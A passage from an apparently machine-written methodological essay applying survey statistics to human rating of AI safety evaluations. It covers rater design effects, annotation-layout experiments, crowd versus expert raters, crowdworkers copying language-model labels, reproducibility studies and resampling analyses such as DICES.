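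Raters can introduce measurement error, as interviewers do, but they are also a sample that may not be representative, as respondents are. The course treats the choice of items to label as a separate question. A safety score therefore depends on both a sample of prompts and a sample of raters, though testers usually treat only the prompts as a sample.

The raters who accept a task may differ from those who avoid it. In *Position*, Eckman and colleagues give the example of a keen cyclist, who is more likely to volunteer to label photographs of blocked bike lanes and more likely to see violations in them. In a safety test, the raters who see more violations could instead be less likely to volunteer. Suppose the strict raters in the earlier example, who make up half of the pool, are half as likely as the lenient ones to accept work with disturbing content. The team would then be one third strict,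 and its average score would be 8.6% instead of 10%. Hiring more raters in the same way would not remove this bias of 1.4 percentage points.

The people who label data are often an unusual group. Eckman and colleagues report that 22% of the labellers for InstructGPT, a model that OpenAI tuned with human feedback, were Filipino and another 22% were Bangladeshi. Beck cites a project in which 48% of the people who labelled English-language tweets for hate speech lived in Venezuela. If raters from one country read a phrase the same way, their labels will be alike. The rater-level design effect does not include this similarity, just as comparing enumerators within one crew misses a mistake by their crew leader.

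Survey researchers correct an unbalanced sample by giving more weight to answers from underrepresented groups. According to Eckman and colleagues, machine-learning researchers typically do not weight their labels. Large labelling projects collect about three labels per item, too few for the raters of any single item to be representative. Weighting could still correct the overall violation rate if testers knew which rater characteristics predicted strictness and recorded them.

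Whether raters should be representative depends on the policy. If it forbids instructions for making a weapon, raters should apply it as its writers meant it, and a specialist may do that better than a cross-section of the public. If it forbids disrespectful portrayals of a group, the result depends on whose idea of respect the test uses, so weighting is more useful for this kind of policy.

### Hiring and training

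On open platforms such as Amazon Mechanical Turk and Prolific, large numbers of people choose small tasks for a fee that the requester usually sets in advance. Vendors supply contracted teams, as they did for AILuminate. Subject experts, such as doctors and lawyers, label answers that take specialist knowledge to judge.

These sources differ in cost and numbers, but how much they differ in quality is less clear. Beck notes that researchers lack systematic comparisons between them, and cites a study of occupation coding in which experts and laypeople reached similar levels of agreement. Experts are also scarce and expensive, so projects can depend on very few of them. With a ρ of 0.02, two experts would provide the equivalent of at most 100 independent labels, however many items they labelled. The two clinicians who found 52% and 70% of the same medical answers appropriate differed by more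 than that ρ would suggest.

Official surveys prepare their interviewers at length. According to the Bureau of Labor Statistics, interviewers for the Current Population Survey, the source of the US unemployment rate, attend classroom lectures, practise, study at home and train on the job. They also receive new self-study material each month and attend periodic refresher sessions. *ESS Round 11 Interviewer Briefing* (2020) says that countries in the European Social Survey should use experienced interviewers with general training and brief them in person on the survey.

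Many raters get far less training and feedback than interviewers do. Eckman and two colleagues write that raters commonly receive a PDF of instructions and start paid labelling immediately, with no feedback and no chance to ask questions. Quality checks come only after the data are complete. Eckman and colleagues recommend that raters pass a test on items with known labels before starting, and report unclear cases early so the instructions can be changed. The three know the field, but their description is general and gives no figures for how many projects follow each practice. One of them works for Prolific, which sells access to raters.

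Some labelling projects do train people carefully. *A Benchmark Dataset of Check-worthy Factual Claims* (2020), which concerns statements in US politics, describes 40 practice sentences that every participant had to label. After each one, the website showed the correct label with an explanation based on the views of three experts. The team also held workshops with at least two experts present. Even so, only 101 of the 405 participants counted as top-quality. The team considered the training important but had no untrained group for comparison.

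These examples compare some of the most careful surveys with ordinary labelling work, so they probably exaggerate the difference between interviewers and raters. Olson and colleagues found that survey organisations have little evidence for many of their training methods, so interviewers' long training is weak evidence that they make fewer mistakes than raters.

Pay and working conditions may affect how carefully raters work and how long they stay. Eckman and colleagues report that many crowdworkers earn less than the minimum wage and have no health insurance or job security. Work with violent or hateful material can cause psychological harm, and Eckman and colleagues treat high turnover as a sign of that harm. Interviewing has not always been secure work either. In a 1986 review, GAO, the US government's audit office, described the Census Bureau's interviewers as part-time.

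Turnover makes it harder to compare model versions, because the raters' general strictness no longer cancels out. Suppose a team of 20 labels one version in spring and a new team of 20 from the same pool labels the next version in autumn. If the choice of raters gives each score a standard error of 0.95 points, as in the earlier example, the difference between the scores would have a standard error of 1.3 points from the change of raters alone.

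### Supervision and checks

Interviewers often work out of their supervisors' sight, so survey organisations check some of their work by contacting respondents again. The quality-control reinterview in the US Consumer Expenditure survey is meant to detect falsification by interviewers, according to *Attachment E CEQ Reinterview Specifications*. Reinterviews that measure response variance serve a different purpose, because even honest interviewers can be inconsistent.

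Survey quality checks have also needed oversight. After a 2013 New York Post report about falsification in the Current Population Survey, the Commerce Department's inspector general recommended an independent quality-assurance process for all survey operations, and the Census Bureau centralised the survey's reinterviews (Census Bureau, 2015). A safety team could similarly have people outside the labelling vendor check the vendor's work.

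Labelling projects usually check raters with test items whose correct labels are already known, either in an entrance quiz or hidden among the ordinary work. A short quiz mainly catches people who are careless or have misunderstood the task. On a quiz of 50 acceptable answers, a rater who wrongly flags 2% of them has a 36% chance of a perfect score, and one who wrongly flags 4% still has a 13% chance. If the true violation rate is 1%, the second rater's measured rate would be about two percentage points higher than the first's.

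Testing raters also spreads the views of whoever labelled the test items. If they misread a clause, raters who read it correctly will fail, and the ones who pass will agree with each other. As with the trainer who taught every rater the strict reading, ρ falls while the bias grows.

Where no list of addresses exists, the European Social Survey (2024) sends someone to make one, and that person may not also conduct the interviews. An interviewer who made the list could leave out homes that were hard to reach. Safety testers could also copy this safeguard. The person who wrote a prompt to provoke a violation has an interest in finding one, so someone else should label the model's answer.

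SHARE Austria (2026) reports that the European Social Survey will stop using interviewers from Round 13 and invite people to answer only online or on paper, after using both interviews and self-completion in Round 12. The change removes the interviewers' influence on the answers, but also the help they gave to people who struggle to read. Labelling can't remove the rater in the same way, because a person or a model still has to judge each answer.

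### How many labels each rater gives

Interviewers' workloads have practical limits, and some surveys add formal ones. The European Social Survey's *Data Collection* page sets a maximum of 48 sample units (people or addresses) per interviewer. If half of them take part, the interviewer completes 24 interviews, and a ρ of 0.02 produces a design effect of only 1.46. A rater does not have to travel and can label thousands of answers.

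The number of labels per rater varies greatly between datasets. *Bringing Survey Methodology to Machine Learning* (Eckman, Kern and colleagues) describes about 900 Prolific annotators who each labelled 50 tweets, giving some 45,000 labels. If ρ were 0.02, raters would contribute a design effect of 1.98. In VariErr, four annotators each labelled all 500 items. If those labels were used to estimate a rate, with the same ρ, the effective number of labels could not exceed 200, however many items each annotator labelled.

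Quality filters can concentrate labels among even fewer people. Keeping only the work of top-quality participants in the factual-claims dataset would shrink its pool from 405 people to 101. The remaining labels might well be more accurate, but each person's habits would affect a rate about four times as much.

Open platforms can produce uneven workloads even with many participants, because some people label only a few items and others continue for days. The table applies the earlier formula for unequal workloads to invented cases with 10,000 items, one label per item and a ρ of 0.02.

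| Who gives the 10,000 labels | Design effect | Effective sample size |
|---|---|---|
| 200 raters, 50 labels each | 1.98 | 5,051 |
| 100 raters, 100 labels each | 2.98 | 3,356 |
| 100 raters, of whom 10 share half the labels | 6.54 | 1,530 |
| 100 raters, of whom 5 share half the labels | 11.51 | 869 |

The effective sample sizes in the last three cases differ by a factor of almost four, but a report that gives only the number of raters would not show this difference. It also needs to give the raters' workloads. The European Social Survey's *ESS10 Quality Report* (2024) has separate tables for the number of interviewers and their workload.

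Testers can prevent this loss by limiting how many items each person may label. But if raters improve with practice, a strict limit keeps replacing experienced people with beginners. In *Position*, Eckman and colleagues consider both improvement and fatigue plausible, so the best limit probably depends on the task.

Another way to control concentration is to set a target for the effective sample size instead of the number of labels. Most countries in Round 12 of the European Social Survey had to reach an effective sample of at least 800 for each method of data collection, after allowing for design effects. If ρ is 0.02 and raters have equal workloads, a safety test would need about 3,920 labels to reach that target with 20 raters, but about 930 with 100.

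### Raters who use language models

Researchers can no longer safely count each rater as an independent judge, because a rater can paste each item into a chatbot and copy its verdict. *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?* (Velutharambath, Falk and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 155 researchers between August 2025 and March 2026. Of the 100 who had collected free-text answers from crowdworkers, 44 had seen responses that they believed came from language models. The proportion was 60% among those with more than five years of crowdsourcing experience. Nine of the 155 said they had used generative AI to complete parts of the survey.

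These figures count researchers who noticed the problem. As for how many workers use language models, Velutharambath and colleagues cite a 2023 estimate that 30–40% relied on them to produce text, and a 2025 study in which 34% of Prolific participants admitted using them for open-ended questions. Neither figure measures how often people use a model to choose a label. Clicking "violation" takes less effort than writing a paragraph, which reduces the temptation to use a model, but a difficult policy combined with payment per item could increase it again.

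Labels copied from a language model are harder to detect than copied prose. Among the researchers who had noticed language-model use, 64% cited an artificial writing style, which labels don't have. The same share cited unusually fast work, which a worker can hide by waiting before clicking. Nearly a third had noticed that several workers gave very similar answers, but similar labels are also the goal of a well-run labelling project.

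Raters who never communicate can still make similar errors if they copy labels from the same model. Suppose 34% of a team copies every label from one model, whose strictness differs from the pool's average by as much as a typical rater's does. When the team estimates a violation rate, the copiers then act as one rater who does 34% of the work. With ρ at 0.02, the effective sample size cannot exceed about 430, however many raters and items the testers add. A team of 200 who each label 100 items would have an effective sample size of about 410, compared with 6,700 if everyone worked independently. This scenario is close to a worst case. If the copiers were divided evenly among five models with unrelated errors, the limit would rise to about 2,160.

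Majority votes also correct fewer errors when raters copy the same model. Suppose each of the three raters in the earlier example, who are wrong on 10% of items, has a 34% chance of copying a shared model that is wrong equally often. Two or more of them will copy on about 27% of items, where the model's label becomes the majority label, and the majority's error rate rises from 2.8% to 4.7%. Agreement between raters, the usual quality check, also rises, even though the labels are worse.

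A good model could instead make the labels more accurate. Eckman and colleagues note in their course that language models have beaten crowdworkers in some cases but can fail on subjective or ambiguous tasks. If the shared model in the example were wrong on only 2% of items, and the raters who copied it were wrong on only those items, the majority vote would be more accurate than with independent raters. The testers would still have fewer independent judgements than they thought, and nothing would warn them about the remaining mistakes.

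A model's labels can influence raters even when testers show those labels openly. *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (2025) describes an experiment with 410 annotators, in which those who saw a language model's suggestions shifted their answers towards the model's distribution of labels. They felt more confident but did not work faster. Models evaluated against these annotators' labels had F1 scores, which combine precision and sensitivity, up to 0.56 higher on some labels than when evaluated against labels from an unaided crowd.

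Checkers who consult a model are a particular problem when they label the verified set that testers use to check an automated judge. If they consult the judge's own model or a similar one, they will repeat some of its mistakes, and no correction based on that set can remove those mistakes.

*Evaluating LLM-Contaminated Crowdsourcing Data Without Ground Truth* (2025) proposes a way to detect workers who copy a language model's labels, without knowing the correct labels. Testers have a language model label the same items, then measure how much one worker's labels help predict another's once the model's labels are known. Careful readers should notice some of the same things that the model misses, so their labels help predict each other's, while a copier's labels add little. The paper also examines copiers who used a different model from the testers'. The signal may be weak when violations are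 rare, because careful readers and models agree on nearly all the items, and only the few disputed ones help distinguish careful readers from copiers.

Precautions against language-model use are common but hard to assess. About three quarters of the researchers who had expected such use took precautions. Most often they warned workers or inserted attention checks, and about a third of them disabled copying and pasting. Velutharambath and colleagues point out that warnings may give workers the idea of using a language model. Contracted raters who work on a vendor's own computers would be easier to monitor, but they could still consult a phone.

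### Why rater error can be easier to measure

Despite these weaknesses, rater pools have a large practical advantage over interviewer teams, because many people can judge exactly the same item. A safety team can show one answer to 20 raters on the same afternoon, whereas a survey respondent asked the same questions by 20 interviewers would remember earlier answers or refuse to continue.

Raters' habits can be measured considerably more precisely than interviewers'. In the example of strict and lenient raters, personal flag rates have a standard deviation of 4.2 percentage points. If an interviewer with similar habits completed 24 interviews with randomly assigned people, the result would have a standard error of about 6.1 points from chance alone, which would hide most of the difference between interviewers. If 20 raters all labelled the same 200 answers, chance would contribute only about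 1.3 points to each rater's deviation from the others. This would take 4,000 labels, or about 67 hours at a minute each.

Repeat judgements are also easier to arrange. The tweet study collected 15 labels for each tweet, three under each of five versions of the task. Projects can also bring the same annotators back after a gap, as VariErr did, so that they are less likely to remember their first judgements. Items with verified labels allow a direct check on bias, whereas survey researchers rarely know a respondent's true answer.

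Testers can also easily vary the order of items between raters, as Eckman and colleagues recommend, and record how long each judgement takes. Their paper *Position* notes that random order conflicts with active learning, in which a program chooses the next items to label by how much they would help train a model. A safety team that uses a fixed test doesn't need to choose items this way.

These advantages exist only if the project consistently records who gave each label. If a vendor gives the same person a new number in each batch, the analysis will treat one rater as several and underestimate the design effect. A persistent anonymous identifier for each rater avoids this.

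## Experiments that change the raters or their instructions

When two teams report different violation rates for the same model, their prompts, raters and instructions usually all differ. An experiment can isolate one cause by keeping the items the same and changing only the raters, the labelling screen, the order of the items or the guidelines. It can also show whether adding raters would help. More raters average out differences between individuals, but not a shift they all share, such as a lower flag rate caused by a badly designed screen.

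### The same tweets on five different screens

In *Annotation Sensitivity*, Kern, Eckman and colleagues (2023) tested how the layout of a task affects labels for hate speech and offensive language. They took 3,000 English tweets from an existing collection and recruited 917 people in the United States through Prolific. A tutorial defined hate speech as language that expresses hatred towards a group or is meant to demean its members. It defined offensive language as anything highly offensive that fell short of hate speech, and a tweet could contain both. The researchers randomly assigned each person one of five designs and up to 50 tweets. Every tweet received three labels under each design, nearly 45,000 in total.

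| Design | Labelled hate speech | Labelled offensive |
|---|---|---|
| Both questions on one screen | 26.8% | 51.6% |
| Two screens per tweet, hate speech first | 29.6% | 58.8% |
| Two screens per tweet, offensive language first | 28.2% | 58.5% |
| All tweets for hate speech, then all again for offensive language | 33.5% | 54.4% |
| All tweets for offensive language, then all again for hate speech | 31.8% | 59.0% |

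Across the five designs, the hate-speech rate varied by 6.7 percentage points and the offensive-language rate by 7.4. The sampling standard errors for 3,000 tweets are about 0.8 and 0.9 points, so each range is about eight standard errors wide. Every design used the same tweets, so the choice of tweets can't explain any of this variation. The five hate-speech rates have a standard deviation of 2.7 points, which is a rough measure of the error from picking one of these designs arbitrarily. Sampling alone would produce a standard error that large in a test of about 290 tweets.

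Different people worked on each design, so chance differences between the groups explain some of the range in hate-speech rates, but they cannot explain all of it. Even if ρ were 0.10, far above the typical value for interviewers, each rate would have a standard error of about 1.2 points, and the highest and lowest rates would still be four standard errors apart. The layout therefore shifted annotators' labels in the same direction, at least on average. Adding annotators to the one-screen design would have made its 26.8% estimate more precise but would not have moved it towards 33.5%.

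Kern and colleagues suspect that the one-screen design is the most common in practice, because it needs the fewest clicks. It also produced the fewest labels of each kind. Annotators may have ticked one box and moved on, or seeing the two categories side by side may have made them draw finer distinctions. The experiment cannot separate these explanations.

The effects of order were smaller. When people went through all their tweets twice, they used each label more often if its question came in the first pass (33.5% against 31.8% for hate speech, and 59.0% against 54.4% for offensive language). Boredom or fatigue could explain this, though the researchers did not test for either. In the designs with two screens per tweet, asking about hate speech first raised the hate speech rate by 1.4 percentage points and left the offensive language rate almost unchanged. The paper reports a t-statistic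 of 5.93 for this increase, which seems too high. Even with 9,000 independent labels per design, the standard error would be about 0.7 points and the t-statistic about 2, unless matching labels by tweet added a great deal of precision.

An earlier experiment by Beck, Eckman and two colleagues, which Kern and colleagues summarise, found a much larger order effect. Annotators labelled 46.6% of tweets as hate speech when the hate speech question came first and 39.3% when it came second. The one-screen design produced the most offensive-language labels in that experiment (40.0%, compared with 35.4% and 33.8% for the other designs) but the fewest in the later one. Because the effect of layout changed direction between the experiments, a safety team could not correct its own score with an adjustment taken from either.

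### What happened to models trained on the labels

Kern and colleagues then trained BERT, an older language model, separately on the labels from each design. They tested each version on 750 tweets not used in training, using labels pooled from all five designs as the standard. Balanced accuracy, the average of sensitivity and specificity, ranged from 77.2% to 80.2% for offensive language and from 68.1% to 70.4% for hate speech. The differences were small, and no design was best for both.

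The models' individual predictions differed more. For offensive language, Krippendorff's alpha between the one-screen model and the others was between 0.68 and 0.75, compared with at least 0.86 among the other four models. Randomness in training would make any two models disagree somewhat, but it doesn't explain why the one-screen model disagreed more with the others. An automated judge trained on labels from a single layout could reproduce that layout's shift.

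The models' measured performance depended on which design had supplied the test labels, and models did no better when their training labels came from the same design. The measured accuracy of automated judges likewise partly reflects the screen that the human checkers used. Many current judges follow a written policy and receive little or no training on human labels, so the design may matter less for their training, but it still affects their measured accuracy.

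### Earlier items and the wording of the task

Beck reports a further analysis from the same line of research, in which annotators became less likely to flag a tweet as hateful or offensive as the task went on. The effect was small but went in the same direction for everyone. Adding raters would reduce it only if each rater then labelled fewer items. Showing the tweets in random order spreads the effect evenly over them, which keeps comparisons between tweets fair, but the overall flagging rate is still lower than it would be with fresh raters.

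Annotators also judged tweets less hateful after a more hateful tweet than after a milder one, which psychologists call a contrast effect. *Creation of the Estonian Subjectivity Dataset* (2025) reports a similar impression from one annotator, who tended to give texts lower subjectivity scores after several highly subjective ones in a row.

If all raters see the items in the same order, contrast effects lead them to misjudge the same items. Giving each rater a different random order turns this shared error into scatter, because a given item then follows severe examples for some raters and mild ones for others. The risk of shared error is greatest when testers show the answers of several models in blocks, because a model whose answers come straight after those of a much worse one may look safer than it is. Mixing the models' answers together prevents this.

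Instructions can produce larger changes in what raters count as a violation. Automated toxicity models tend to rate statements in African American English as more toxic than others. In an experiment cited by Beck, annotators who were told to consider the dialect and the writer's likely background labelled fewer statements as toxic. This shift may well have removed an error, if the annotators had been mistaking dialect for hostility, but only a comparison with the intended policy can show whether the labels improved.

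*Activating the Annotator* (2026) found that a preparatory task raised harm ratings and made them somewhat more scattered. Sixty people completed the task, which was meant to draw on their lived experience, and 44 others did not. Both groups rated the harm in the same 30 scenarios. The mean rating was 3.12 with the task and 2.78 without it. The task raised ratings by 0.28 among people with relevant experience and by 0.40 among those without. In the control group, these two kinds of rater differed by 0.20. In this small sample, the task seems to have affected ratings more than the raters' backgrounds did.

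The ratings also spread more widely over the scale, and their entropy, a measure of how evenly people used the different ratings, rose from 1.88 to 2.05 bits. Part of this rise may be an artefact, because entropy estimates increase with the number of labels, and each scenario had about 20 labels with the task but 15 without it. On a five-point scale, the extra labels would account for roughly 0.05 of the 0.17 bits. More raters could average out the remaining scatter, but the mean would still be higher.

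### Experts and crowd workers

In *Experts, Errors, and Context*, Freitag, Foster and colleagues (2021) directly compared trained and untrained raters of translations. They collected new ratings for translations from a 2020 competition, including some human translations. Crowd workers and professional translators scored the same segments on the same scale from 0 to 6. For English to German, each segment received one rating from a pool of 276 crowd workers and three from a pool of six professionals.

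| English to German | Crowd workers | Professionals |
|---|---|---|
| Best human translation | 5.31 | 5.16 |
| Second human translation | 5.20 | 4.90 |
| Human paraphrase of a translation | 5.04 | 4.32 |
| Average of seven machine systems | 5.00 | 3.68 |

The crowd workers scored the best human translation about as highly as the professionals did, but they were 1.3 points more generous to the machine translations. As a result, their scores showed only about a fifth of the gap that the professionals found between the best human translation and the average machine system. This extra generosity is the model-by-rater term from the earlier variance formula, except that a whole type of rater shares it. With 276 people, individual habits largely average out, so recruiting more crowd workers would not have recovered the rest of the gap.

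The effect on rankings depended on the languages. For English to German, the professionals and the crowd agreed on the order of 42 of the 45 pairs. For Chinese to English, they agreed on only 27 of 44, excluding one pair that the professionals scored equally. The professionals ranked the two human translations in the top two places, whereas the crowd ranked a machine system first and one of the human translations seventh. Some of this disagreement was probably random variation, because eight of the ten crowd averages lay between 4.99 and 5.11. More crowd ratings would have settled the crowd's order, but they probably still would not have shown the gap that the professionals found between human and machine translations.

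The paper mostly discusses an even larger change. The competition's official evaluation ranked the paraphrased human translation last of ten, while a second group of professionals, who marked individual errors, ranked it third. But the official evaluation also used a different scale and procedure, so the change may not be due to the raters alone. The comparison on the shared scale is better evidence about raters, even though the rankings changed less.

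*Attaining the Unattainable?* (2018) cites an earlier project covering 11 languages, in which crowd workers also gave machine translations higher marks than professionals did for every language pair. Crowd workers and professionals differ in experience, training and probably pay, so, as with interviewer training, we can't tell from these comparisons how much a particular course of instruction would help.

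Professionals also differed from one another. In Freitag and colleagues' Chinese-to-English data, the six who marked errors gave average penalties from 3.50 to 6.27, though they worked on partly different documents. If the differences came entirely from the raters, using six people would give the overall penalty a standard error of about 8% of its value. Using more professionals would reduce this error. It has little effect on the ranking of the systems, because each professional rated all ten systems on the documents assigned to them.

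### Experts on health answers

Health researchers have also compared experts with laypeople, but they haven't always asked both groups to rate the same qualities. For *Faithful or Just Plausible?* (2026), five physicians and ten laypeople rated three language models' answers to 30 patient questions, without knowing which model wrote each answer. The physicians rated qualities including medical accuracy and potential harm, while the laypeople rated trustworthiness, ease of understanding and how easily they could act on the advice. Comparing these ratings can show whether laypeople trust answers that physicians consider harmful. But a safety team choosing between the two groups needs to know whether laypeople would miss harm if asked to look for it, which this design can't test.

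Expert qualifications don't guarantee consistent labels. In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (2026), three psychiatrists used a calibrated rubric to rate 360 model answers about mental health. They disagreed most about suicide and self-harm, where the safety rules were clearest, and least about attention deficit hyperactivity disorder. The study calls the disagreement systematic because each psychiatrist applied a coherent clinical philosophy, and these philosophies differed on risk and on how directive a model should be.

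Systematic disagreement of this kind is still variation between raters, so adding psychiatrists would bring the average rating closer to the profession's. The study's objection to such averaging is that it discards a real dispute about good care. A developer who needs a single violation rate could instead choose one clinical standard, write it into the policy and report how the rate changes under other standards.

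Rater error can also come from carelessness. One of three physicians in *Judge-dependent safety gains and model-specific helpfulness costs of evidence-sufficiency prompting* (2026) labelled 87.8% of the answers in one set unsafe, after flagging only 5.8% in another. This physician gave almost identical written reasons for 79 of 90 answers and marked none as cut off, while the other two marked 17 and 19. The researchers discarded this physician's labels. The remaining two physicians agreed on 97.1% of the answers they could judge.

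A small team has little protection against such a rater. Suppose the other two physicians had each flagged 5% of the answers. The average of all three would have been about 33%, although a majority vote would have flagged at most 10%. In a team of 20 whose other members flagged 5%, one such rater would still raise the average by about four points. Adding raters reduces the effect of the mistake, but finding and removing it works much better. Here the written reasons revealed the mistake, and a form with only a "safe" or "unsafe" button would not have collected them.

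### Repeating evaluations in other laboratories

When a different team repeats an evaluation, it uses different raters and unavoidably changes some details of the procedure. ReproHum, a project involving many laboratories, has had new teams repeat published human evaluations of language systems. Its organisers obtained detailed information from the original researchers and asked the repeating teams not to discuss their work with one another. Belz, Thomson and colleagues (2025), in *The 2025 ReproNLP Shared Task on Reproducibility of Evaluations in NLP*, report eight repeats of six experiments. They checked how many pairs of systems stayed in the same order.

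| What people judged | Evaluators in each repeat | Pairs in the original order |
|---|---|---|
| Readability of questions about children's stories | 5 | 3 of 3 |
| Factual errors in scientific definitions | 2 | 1 of 3 |
| Informativeness of summaries | 7 | 6 of 6 |
| Meaning preserved after a change of style | 6 | 6 of 15 |
| Overall quality of summaries | 4 and 4 | 1 of 1 and 0 of 1 |
| Meaning preserved in paraphrases | 120 and 120 | 6 of 6 and 6 of 6 |

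The repeats upheld 29 of 41 pairs, or 71%, where chance would give about half. Five of the eight repeats upheld every pair. The total depends heavily on the style experiment, in which the original study's best system came last in the repeat. Without that experiment, the total would be 23 of 26, or 88%.

Scores can change substantially even when the ranking of systems does not. In the readability experiment, all three systems scored between 0.57 and 0.94 points lower in the repeat, on a scale from 1 to 5. Other raters might not show the same drop, since each team had only five people and the repeat may have used stricter ones.

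The definitions experiment most resembles a safety test, because evaluators gave a yes-or-no verdict on each item. In the original experiment, both evaluators found an error in 16%, 33% and 67% of the definitions from the three systems. In the repeat, the figures were 57%, 51% and 54%. With 100 definitions per system, the sampling standard error would be at most five points, far less than the 41-point change for the first system. Since each team had two people, differences between individuals are a plausible cause, and more evaluators might have removed much of the gap. But the two teams may also have understood "error" differently, and recruiting more evaluators in the same way would not correct that.

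Belz and colleagues also gave the definitions task to language models, whose ranking matched the original one. The researchers take this as a sign that the repeat was the outlier, but this is weak evidence because the models could share the original pair's mistakes.

Their measure of variation, which covers more studies, is the spread between the original score and its repeats as a percentage of the average, corrected for small samples. Across 26 experiments repeated between 2023 and 2025, 8 had good repeatability by the project's rough standard (variation up to about 10%), 13 had medium repeatability and 5 had poor repeatability. Experiments with more evaluators usually did better, as expected if much of the variation were random. In one exception, evaluators counted contradicted facts in texts, and the variation was 85% even though each version had more than 130 people, so having many evaluators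 is apparently not enough to make a difficult task repeatable. However, these comparisons are between different experiments, and those with more evaluators may also have had easier tasks.

Repeat studies have had mixed results. *ReproHum #0087-01* (Loakman and Lin, 2024) repeated a ranking of explanations for fact-checking verdicts and supported the original conclusions, with slight variation. *ReproHum #0927-03* (Dinkar, Abercrombie and Rieser) could not reproduce an evaluation of fluency. Its participants were more inclined to prefer one of the system responses. The researchers had limited information about the original study and no access to its participants, so they could not tell whether the people or the procedure had changed the result.

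### How far the results apply to safety scores

The size of the shifts in the tweet experiment depends on how debatable the tweets were. Kern and colleagues deliberately included many disputed tweets, and earlier annotators had disagreed on about 64% of the sample. A typical safety test contains far more clear refusals, which raters will label the same way whichever version of the screen they see.

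A rough calculation suggests that the effect of screen choice on a safety test depends heavily on the share of debatable answers. If the entire 6.7-point shift in hate-speech labels came from the tweets that had divided people before, the shift among those tweets was about 10.4 points. If 5% of the answers in a safety test were equally debatable, the choice of screen could move the violation rate by about 0.5 points. That is more than five times the sampling standard error of 0.09 points for 12,000 items at a true rate of 1%. If only 1% of the answers were debatable, the shift would be about 0.1 points, roughly the same as the standard error. Testers could estimate the share of debatable answers by having several people label a random sample.

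The translation results are harder to apply to safety evaluations. Professional translators can compare a translation with its source, but for many safety rules, no profession has a comparable skill. Where expertise does apply, as with instructions for making a weapon, crowd workers might overlook violations as they overlooked faults in machine translations. If they missed half the violations, a true violation rate of 1% would appear as 0.5%, however many workers rated the outputs.

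The tweet experiment was also limited to English text and annotators in the United States, and Kern and colleagues could not say which of the five designs was best. They suggest varying the layout somewhat in every labelling task. A safety team that uses only one layout cannot detect how much the violation rate depends on it. If the team assigned raters to several layouts at random, it could measure this effect and include it in its error bar.

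## Resampling studies of datasets with many raters per item

Repeating an evaluation with new people is expensive, so most experiments on raters try only a few versions of a task. Resampling is a cheaper way to see how much a result depends on its raters. Researchers collect an unusually large number of labels for each item, then use a computer to draw thousands of smaller evaluations from them, each with a different selection of items and labels. The spread of the results approximates how much they would vary if many teams repeated the evaluation. Statisticians call this repeated drawing a bootstrap.

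### DICES and two larger collections

Of the datasets in these studies, DICES-350 is the closest to a safety evaluation. For *DICES Dataset*, Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues (2023) selected 350 conversations in which people tried to provoke a chatbot into an unsafe answer. All 123 raters, based in the United States, judged the chatbot's last answer in every conversation on 16 questions about harm, bias, misinformation, politics and policy violations. A "yes" to any question marked the conversation as unsafe. The median judgement took two minutes, so the 43,050 judgements took roughly 1,400 hours. Aroyo and colleagues then removed 19 raters whose work looked careless, for instance because they worked suspiciously fast or gave every conversation the same label. The remaining 104 rated conversations unsafe 33% of the time and safe about 60% of the time, and were otherwise unsure.

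In this crossed design, all the raters judged the same conversations, so analysts can estimate the variance between raters separately from the variance between items.

It follows from the variance formula for crossed designs that raters add more error to the score than items do when

V(rater)/V(item) > number of raters/number of items

The threshold is 0.30 for 104 raters and 350 conversations, but it would be 0.014 if only five people had rated the same conversations. The ratio of the variances was 0.033 in the earlier example of strict and lenient raters. At that ratio, the choice of raters would matter more than the choice of conversations with five raters, but much less with the full DICES pool.

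Korn and Welty (2026) describe two larger collections in *Building better AI benchmarks*. The Stanford toxicity data contain 107,620 social media comments with labels from 17,280 people, and D3code contains 4,554 items that 4,309 people from 21 countries rated for offensiveness. Neither is fully crossed, because no one could label more than a small part of so much text.

### Simulating a good model and a worse one

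Korn and Welty of Google Research, with colleagues at the Rochester Institute of Technology, have used datasets with many raters per item to simulate how many labels testers need to tell a good model from a slightly worse one. The models in these studies label items, as an automated judge does, and testers compare the models' labels with those of people.

1. Choose a number of items, N, and a number of labels per item, K. The budget is N × K labels.
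2. Draw N items with K human labels each. These are the reference labels.
3. Draw another set of human labels for the same items and call it model A. This model is as good as a second group of people.
4. Draw a further set in the same way, but corrupt part of it at random. This is model B, and a number called ε sets the amount of damage.
5. Score A and B against the reference labels and record the difference.
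6. Repeat this many times, then do the same with the labels of A and B mixed together, so that neither model is better.
7. Calculate how often the difference between the mixed models exceeds the difference between the real A and B. This is the p-value.

A p-value near zero means that the budget reliably reveals the damage to B. The researchers count a budget as sufficient if the p-value is below 0.05, the conventional threshold.

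In an early version of this work, *How Many Ratings per Item are Necessary for Reliable Significance Testing?* (2024), Homan, Korn and colleagues fitted probability distributions to the original labels and generated new labels from those distributions, rather than drawing from the original labels directly. One of their measures was mean absolute error, the average distance between a model's mean rating of an item and the human mean. With 1,000 items, they needed at least 25 raters per item, or 25,000 labels in total, to detect the difference. That is far more labels than most test sets contain.

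Such budgets depend heavily on how different the two models are. They also do not apply directly to a violation rate, which is based on people's judgments of a chatbot's answers and may have no reference labels. Homan and colleagues suggest adapting the method by simulating the ratings that each chatbot's answers receive, which would need a different measure for comparing the two chatbots.

### More items or more raters per item

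With a fixed budget, collecting more labels per item means labelling fewer items. In *Forest vs Tree*, Pandita, Korn and colleagues (2025) searched for the best balance between the number of items and the number of labels per item, using two kinds of measure. Accuracy is the share of items on which the model's most common label matches the most common human label. Total variation is the difference between the distributions of human and model labels. If 11 of 20 people flag an answer and all 20 of the model's labels flag it, the answer counts as a match under accuracy, but the total variation is 45 percentage points.

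The table shows the smallest budget sufficient to detect the damaged model at ε = 0.3 and the number of labels per item that gave the lowest p-value at that budget.

| Dataset | Accuracy: budget | Accuracy: labels per item | Total variation: budget | Total variation: labels per item |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DICES | 1,000 | 1 | 500 | 80 |
| Stanford toxicity | 2,500 | 1 | 1,000 | 120 |
| D3code | 2,500 | 2 | 1,000 | 140 |
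| Job tweets, 5 categories | 250 | 1 | 250 | 40 |
| Job tweets, 12 categories | 500 | 100 | 250 | 240 |

When accuracy was the metric, one or two labels per item mostly worked best, because a majority vote reduces all the labels on an item to a single verdict. Once the majority is clear, more labels don't change the verdict, whereas a new item adds another comparison. Extra labels can also hide the damage to model B, because its undamaged labels outvote the corrupted ones. With total variation, each extra label makes the comparison more precise, because it helps to show how opinion on the item is divided.

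With one label per item, accuracy and total variation both depend only on whether the model's label matches the human one. In a simulation based on the toxicity data, with 2,500 labels in total, model A scored better on both measures in 86% of runs when each item had one label. With 250 labels on each of ten items, A still scored better on total variation in 87% of runs, but on accuracy in only 23%.

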